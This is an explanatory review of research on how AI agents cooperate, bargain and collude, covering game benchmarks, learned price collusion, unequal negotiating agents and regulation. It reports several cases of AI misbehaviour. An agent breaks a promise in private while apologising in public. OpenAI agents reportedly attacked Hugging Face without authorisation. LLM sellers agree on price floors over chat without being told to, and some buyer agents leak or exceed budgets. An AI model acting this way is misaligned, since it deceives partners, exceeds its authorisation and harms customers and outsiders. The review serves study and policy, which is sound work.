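The first-round leader came last by Elo in the final round, below a baseline that it had easily beaten before. Part of the change may be chance, because it was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner in the first round. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of games. In the final round, the first-round leader was 128 points behind the winner, so the winner should beat it 68% of the time.

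The change of co-players may also have mattered. The first-round leader chose among several "personalities" to counter whoever it faced, and its choices may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against strong rivals. The ranking method also mattered, as one alternative placed the eventual winner 13th in the first round. Anyone claiming that one agent is more cooperative than another therefore has to name the co-players and the ranking method.

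### Scoring what agents think and say

*M3-Bench*, by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), scores an agent's actions, stated reasoning and messages separately, because two agents can reach the same result for different reasons. The researchers tested 11 models, most of them from late 2025, on 24 games at four levels of difficulty. Each model played against every type of opponent, including fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. Fifty people played the same games. The table shows some average scores, out of 100, on the hardest level, where players have private information or hidden roles.

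| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, which are built for long reasoning, scored highest for their reasoning but far lower for their messages. Xie and colleagues call this "overthink-undercommunicate". It could hurt them in negotiation, where working out a good deal doesn't help unless the other side accepts it.

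They also conclude that people are much more consistent than models across the three scores, but the evidence is mixed. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, people's scores range only from 68 to 72, while GPT-5.1's range from 76 to 90. Averaged over the whole level, however, people's three scores span 7 points, while those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each span 2 to 3 points.

Another difficulty is that Claude Opus 4.5 judged the models' stated reasoning even though it was one of the models tested. A language model also judged the messages, and such judges may have their own preferences or blind spots. The researchers report that their main conclusions held with a different judge. They also point out that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. Most of the games are classics that the models have probably read about, so M3-Bench is a better test of unfamiliar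 partners than of unfamiliar situations.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives an example of why stated reasoning is still worth reading. An agent trained to be antisocial shared a fishery with four ordinary agents. In the first month, it caught 30 tons while the others caught 10 each. After the others complained, it promised to keep to 10, but in its private plan for the second month it chose to catch 12, a breach small enough to pass for a mistake. It later apologised in public. Someone who saw only the catches might have concluded that the agent was learning to cooperate, but over the following months it kept taking more than the others as the fish ran out. A prosocial agent in the same position kept close to the others' catches.

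### Do more capable models cooperate more?

More capable models have not reliably cooperated more. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in a version of Cleanup and in an orchard where apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. No model fully solved either problem, and the stronger models mostly just failed later. In the orchard, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 earned about as much as it would have from greedy play. The GPT models and the open-source models stripped the trees early in every trial and did not improve with experience.

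One possible explanation is that better reasoning makes a model follow the stated incentives more closely. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, predict that better reasoning will increase cooperation in games that reward cooperation and reduce it in games that reward defection. The gossip experiments described earlier fit this prediction fairly well, because the reasoning models mostly helped others only when doing so benefited them.

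Downes and colleagues also cite a study in which reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, where each player gains by letting the others pay for something they all share. According to their summary of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), groups of newer models reached worse collective results when agents put individual gain before the collective benefit. If this holds more widely, customers' instructions to their agents will matter at least as much as the models, and a customer who asks only for the best price may get less cooperation from a better model.

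Some of the cooperation in language models may come from the human writing they learn from rather than from developers' efforts to make them helpful. Downes and colleagues cite work on Llama-3-8B in which the model tended to cooperate more before it was trained to follow instructions than afterwards. This was one model in one game, but it is a reason to be cautious about attributing agreeable behaviour to instruction training.

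Language models also don't cooperate the way people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) puts human cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma studies at 20% to 50%. Every model tested either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. In a repeated public goods game, people usually contribute less over time, but only one of 11 models did, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. When agents could pay to punish each other, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. An agent that has practised only with language models could therefore badly misjudge how people will respond.

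*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites findings that results vary with the model, the language and the persona, and that cooperation based on repeated play weakens when the co-players differ from each other. Tests in which every player is a copy of the same model do not measure this weakening.

### Which acts count as cooperation?

All these results depend on which acts someone chose to count as cooperative, and a pilot experiment by Downes and colleagues shows how a reasonable-looking choice can mislead. Groups of four agents drew supplies from a common store over eight periods. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50 and lost 20 per period, so it had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period to survive. The program granted every request in full, so taking more harmed nobody, although the store looked like a shared resource that greedy agents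 could exhaust. Even so, 13 of 60 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt after taking an average of only 13.4 per period. A test that treated restraint as cooperation would have scored them well, although their restraint helped no one. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot contained no real dilemma and so could not measure cooperation.

The Concordia score is ambiguous in a different way. Smith and colleagues describe it in their general method as the share of players who act cooperatively, but in the details of the contest as each agent's own return, which a language model assigned. If a visitor defects in a group with four players who always cooperate, the share of cooperative players falls only from 100% to 80%, and the visitor's own return may rise. The organisers tried to avoid such conflicts by designing scenarios in which agents usually had to cooperate to do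 well.

Even then, the designers must decide whose gains matter. In the strike scenario, the workers cooperate with each other to win higher wages at the boss's expense.

Melting Pot's main score has a similar gap. It counts only the focal agents' rewards, so a visitor can score well by taking from everyone else. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much the background players earn and how evenly those earnings are distributed. In their experiments, background players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. But in the game based on Chicken, their earnings were also slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to exploit.

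## Who can lose when agents bargain and cooperate better?

Cooperation can hurt outsiders, like the boss in the strike scenario. Dafoe and colleagues described several ways better cooperative skills could do harm.

Agents that cooperate can exclude outsiders or collude against them, so that the group's members gain and everyone else loses. For example, reputation systems on hidden online markets help criminals trust each other, which harms their victims. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, many OpenAI agents worked together without authorisation to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

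The skills an agent uses to make promises also make its threats more effective. An agent that understands what its partner needs also knows what the partner fears losing, and an agent that can commit to helping can also commit to causing harm. The agent that makes the threat gains and the target loses, and the agent may not have to carry out the threat, as in the joint venture described earlier.

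Agents may also become stronger competitors while learning to cooperate. Rivalry between groups gives the members of each group a reason to work together, so Dafoe and colleagues think it could be a good way to teach cooperation. But when one group wins, its rivals are worse off. Cooperation also often depends on punishment, which makes it hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to coerce.

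Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill will do more good than harm. They argue that those who cooperate benefit directly, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out if both sides improve together, as when two chess players both train. They also point out that large cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones in evolution and human history.

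### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two shops sell similar mugs to 1,000 potential customers. Each mug costs the shop $1, and each shop can charge $1.47 or $1.93. The prices and profits follow from a market model used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The table gives shop 1's profit first.

| | Shop 2 charges $1.47 | Shop 2 charges $1.93 |
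|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 charges $1.47 | $222, $222 | $368, $115 |
| Shop 1 charges $1.93 | $115, $368 | $337, $337 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the higher price. The lower price is the competitive one, at which neither shop could gain by changing its price alone. The higher price is the monopoly price, which maximizes the two shops' joint profit.

If both shops raise their price to $1.93, each earns $115 more. But 217 of their 943 customers stop buying, and the other 726 pay 46 cents more each, or $334 in total. The customers therefore lose more than the $230 that the shops gain.

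A shop that undercuts its rival gains $31 in the first week. If the rival responds by cutting its price for good, the first shop earns $115 less in every later week. The threat of that loss can keep both prices high, much as punishment led agents to keep most promises in Diplomacy. But customers would be better off if this cooperation broke down. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. It is hard to prosecute because competition law generally requires an agreement.

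### Can simple learning programs collude?

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how much each action seems to be worth in each situation. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round it updated one of them:

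*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s* is the pair of previous prices, *a* is the price the seller has just charged and π is the resulting profit. The last term is the value of the best price *a*′ that the seller could charge next, given the new pair of prices *s*′. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs started by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time.

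The researchers measured collusion by how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

With two sellers, Δ was between 70% and 90%, depending on α and on how quickly the sellers stopped experimenting. At 85%, each mug shop would earn about $320. Without communicating, the programs learned to punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to the earlier prices. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future profits counted for much less, Δ fell to 16%, close to the 12% that rounding to the available prices could produce by itself.

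With mid-range settings, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds, or more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but prices began to rise much earlier.

Other researchers dispute how widely the result applies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which apparent collusion arose because the algorithms experimented too little. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests seven other learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings. This shows that learning from profits need not lead to collusion, but it is not a failed replication of the 2020 study, because the seven algorithms did not include Q-learning and the main market was different.

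Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Firms rarely disclose how such software works, so it is unclear whether the programs learned to collude as the Q-learners did.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much sooner. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 agents, told only to maximise long-run profit, reached high prices within 300 rounds without communicating. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

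Lee extended this design to four sellers and to models from four companies. Each agent saw the prices from the last 20 rounds and its own sales and profit, and kept short notes for itself. The prompt did not mention coordination or undercutting. The table shows Δ when all four sellers used the same model.

| Model | Δ |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
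| GPT-5 nano | none |

The GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove away so many customers that the sellers lost as well. All four models were their companies' cheapest and ran at the lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models might behave differently.

Using different models did not generally protect buyers. As a group, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than the others, although the one with a seller from each company was significantly less collusive. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more.

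Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that some differences between sellers do affect how far prices rise above the competitive level. They tested this using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22% |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| one with more market data than the other | 7% |
| one larger model, one smaller | 21% |
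| three patient agents | 36% |
| four patient agents | 11% |
| five patient agents | 3% |

An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble detecting and punishing a price cut. A difference in model size did not encourage undercutting, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, but adding more sellers eventually helped buyers.

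The way a company deploys a model can also affect prices. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, language-model agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and could see all recent prices. Other agents received only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose how likely they were to charge each price. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level.

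None of these sellers could talk to each other, but in an informal simulation described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices without being told to collude. One agent proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next round and promise not to undercut each other. Such agreements are explicit, so the legal difficulty with tacit collusion would not arise in the same way.

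These are all laboratory markets, but companies have started to give AI some control over real prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta Airlines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares.

### When one side has a better agent

A buyer or seller can also lose out when the other side has a stronger agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To measure the effect of unequal agents, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones.

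Compared with negotiations between two strong agents, buyers with a weak agent paid about 1% to 2% more. Sellers with a weak agent received about 9.5% less on average, and 14% less with GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lower earnings, but their figures compare prices, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a seller pays $80 for an item and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100, its profit falls by almost half, from $20 to $10.50.

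Some agents also exceeded their buyers' budgets. The smallest Qwen model did so in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened mostly when budgets were low, including some that the researchers had set below the seller's cost. When budgets were generous, agents bargained less hard. Some revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the listed retail price.

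These models are now old, and the better ones already avoided many of the mistakes. But *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that frontier models still show exploitative patterns in bargaining, which suggests that general improvements in models won't remove them all.

Anthropic's Project Deal tested unequal agents with real people's possessions. The company ran four versions of the marketplace at once, but participants exchanged goods in only one, a version where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. Two other versions gave each participant an even chance of having a weaker agent, Haiku 4.5, instead. In one of these two, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38. In the other, Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

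Participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so a tougher prompt probably would not have made up for a weaker model.

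The participants traded with colleagues and each received $100 to spend, so the trial doesn't show how large the losses would be among strangers or on bigger purchases.

### Skills that favour joint gains

Dafoe and colleagues suggest concentrating on skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. For example, an agent can ignore a message that takes no resources to send, so better communication may do little to help others coerce it. A contract that needs both parties' consent is also safer than a device that lets one party commit itself to a threat.

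The evidence for this reply is mostly theoretical. The Advantage Alignment agents described earlier show that training can make an agent willing to cooperate and hard to exploit, at least in small two-player games. But these skills protect only the agents making the deal. Two sellers can willingly agree to a high price, and an optional chat channel can help them do so. In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, any agent could veto a contract that harmed it, but customers cannot veto an agreement between sellers.

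### Rules and monitoring

Rules can protect people outside the deal. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied pairs of firms run by language models that chose how much of two products to sell. According to Lee's summary, an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a prompt prohibiting it did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sellers did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. The studies used different markets and models, so a prompt may help in some cases, but it is weaker protection than enforcement.

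Keppo and colleagues also think their results support limits on data-sharing between competitors, a practice the US Department of Justice targeted in its case against the rent-pricing company RealPage. However, their experiment gave one seller less data than the other and did not test a rule that restricts both. Public prices are also hard to hide from rivals. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers on Amazon can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query.

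Bichler and colleagues found that the information an agent receives and how often it sets prices can change the outcome, so an inspector would have to examine these as well as the model and its prompt. Deciding whom to hold responsible is also difficult, because in Lee's mixed markets the seller that led prices upward earned less than those that followed. A penalty aimed only at the leader would miss the firms that gained most.

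### Better agents for weaker parties

Giving both sides equally capable agents should reduce losses from unequal bargaining. Zhu and colleagues' results support this, since the weaker side got better prices when it had the stronger model. But consumers may gain less from stronger models than merchants do. Replacing the worst buyer model with the best changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while the choice of seller model changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, the advantage of a stronger model was about the same for buyers and sellers, so this difference may depend on the market.

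A strong agent also can't find its user a cheaper seller if all the sellers keep prices high. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on the further danger that online platforms and sellers each learn to exploit biases in the AI agents that shop for people. Buyers can lose this way even if the platform and the sellers never make an agreement.

Competition between developers may not close the gap either, because people who don't notice that their agent gets worse deals have little reason to replace it. A platform or consumer group could test agents on the same purchases and publish the prices they obtain, so users could see a difference that participants in Project Deal missed.
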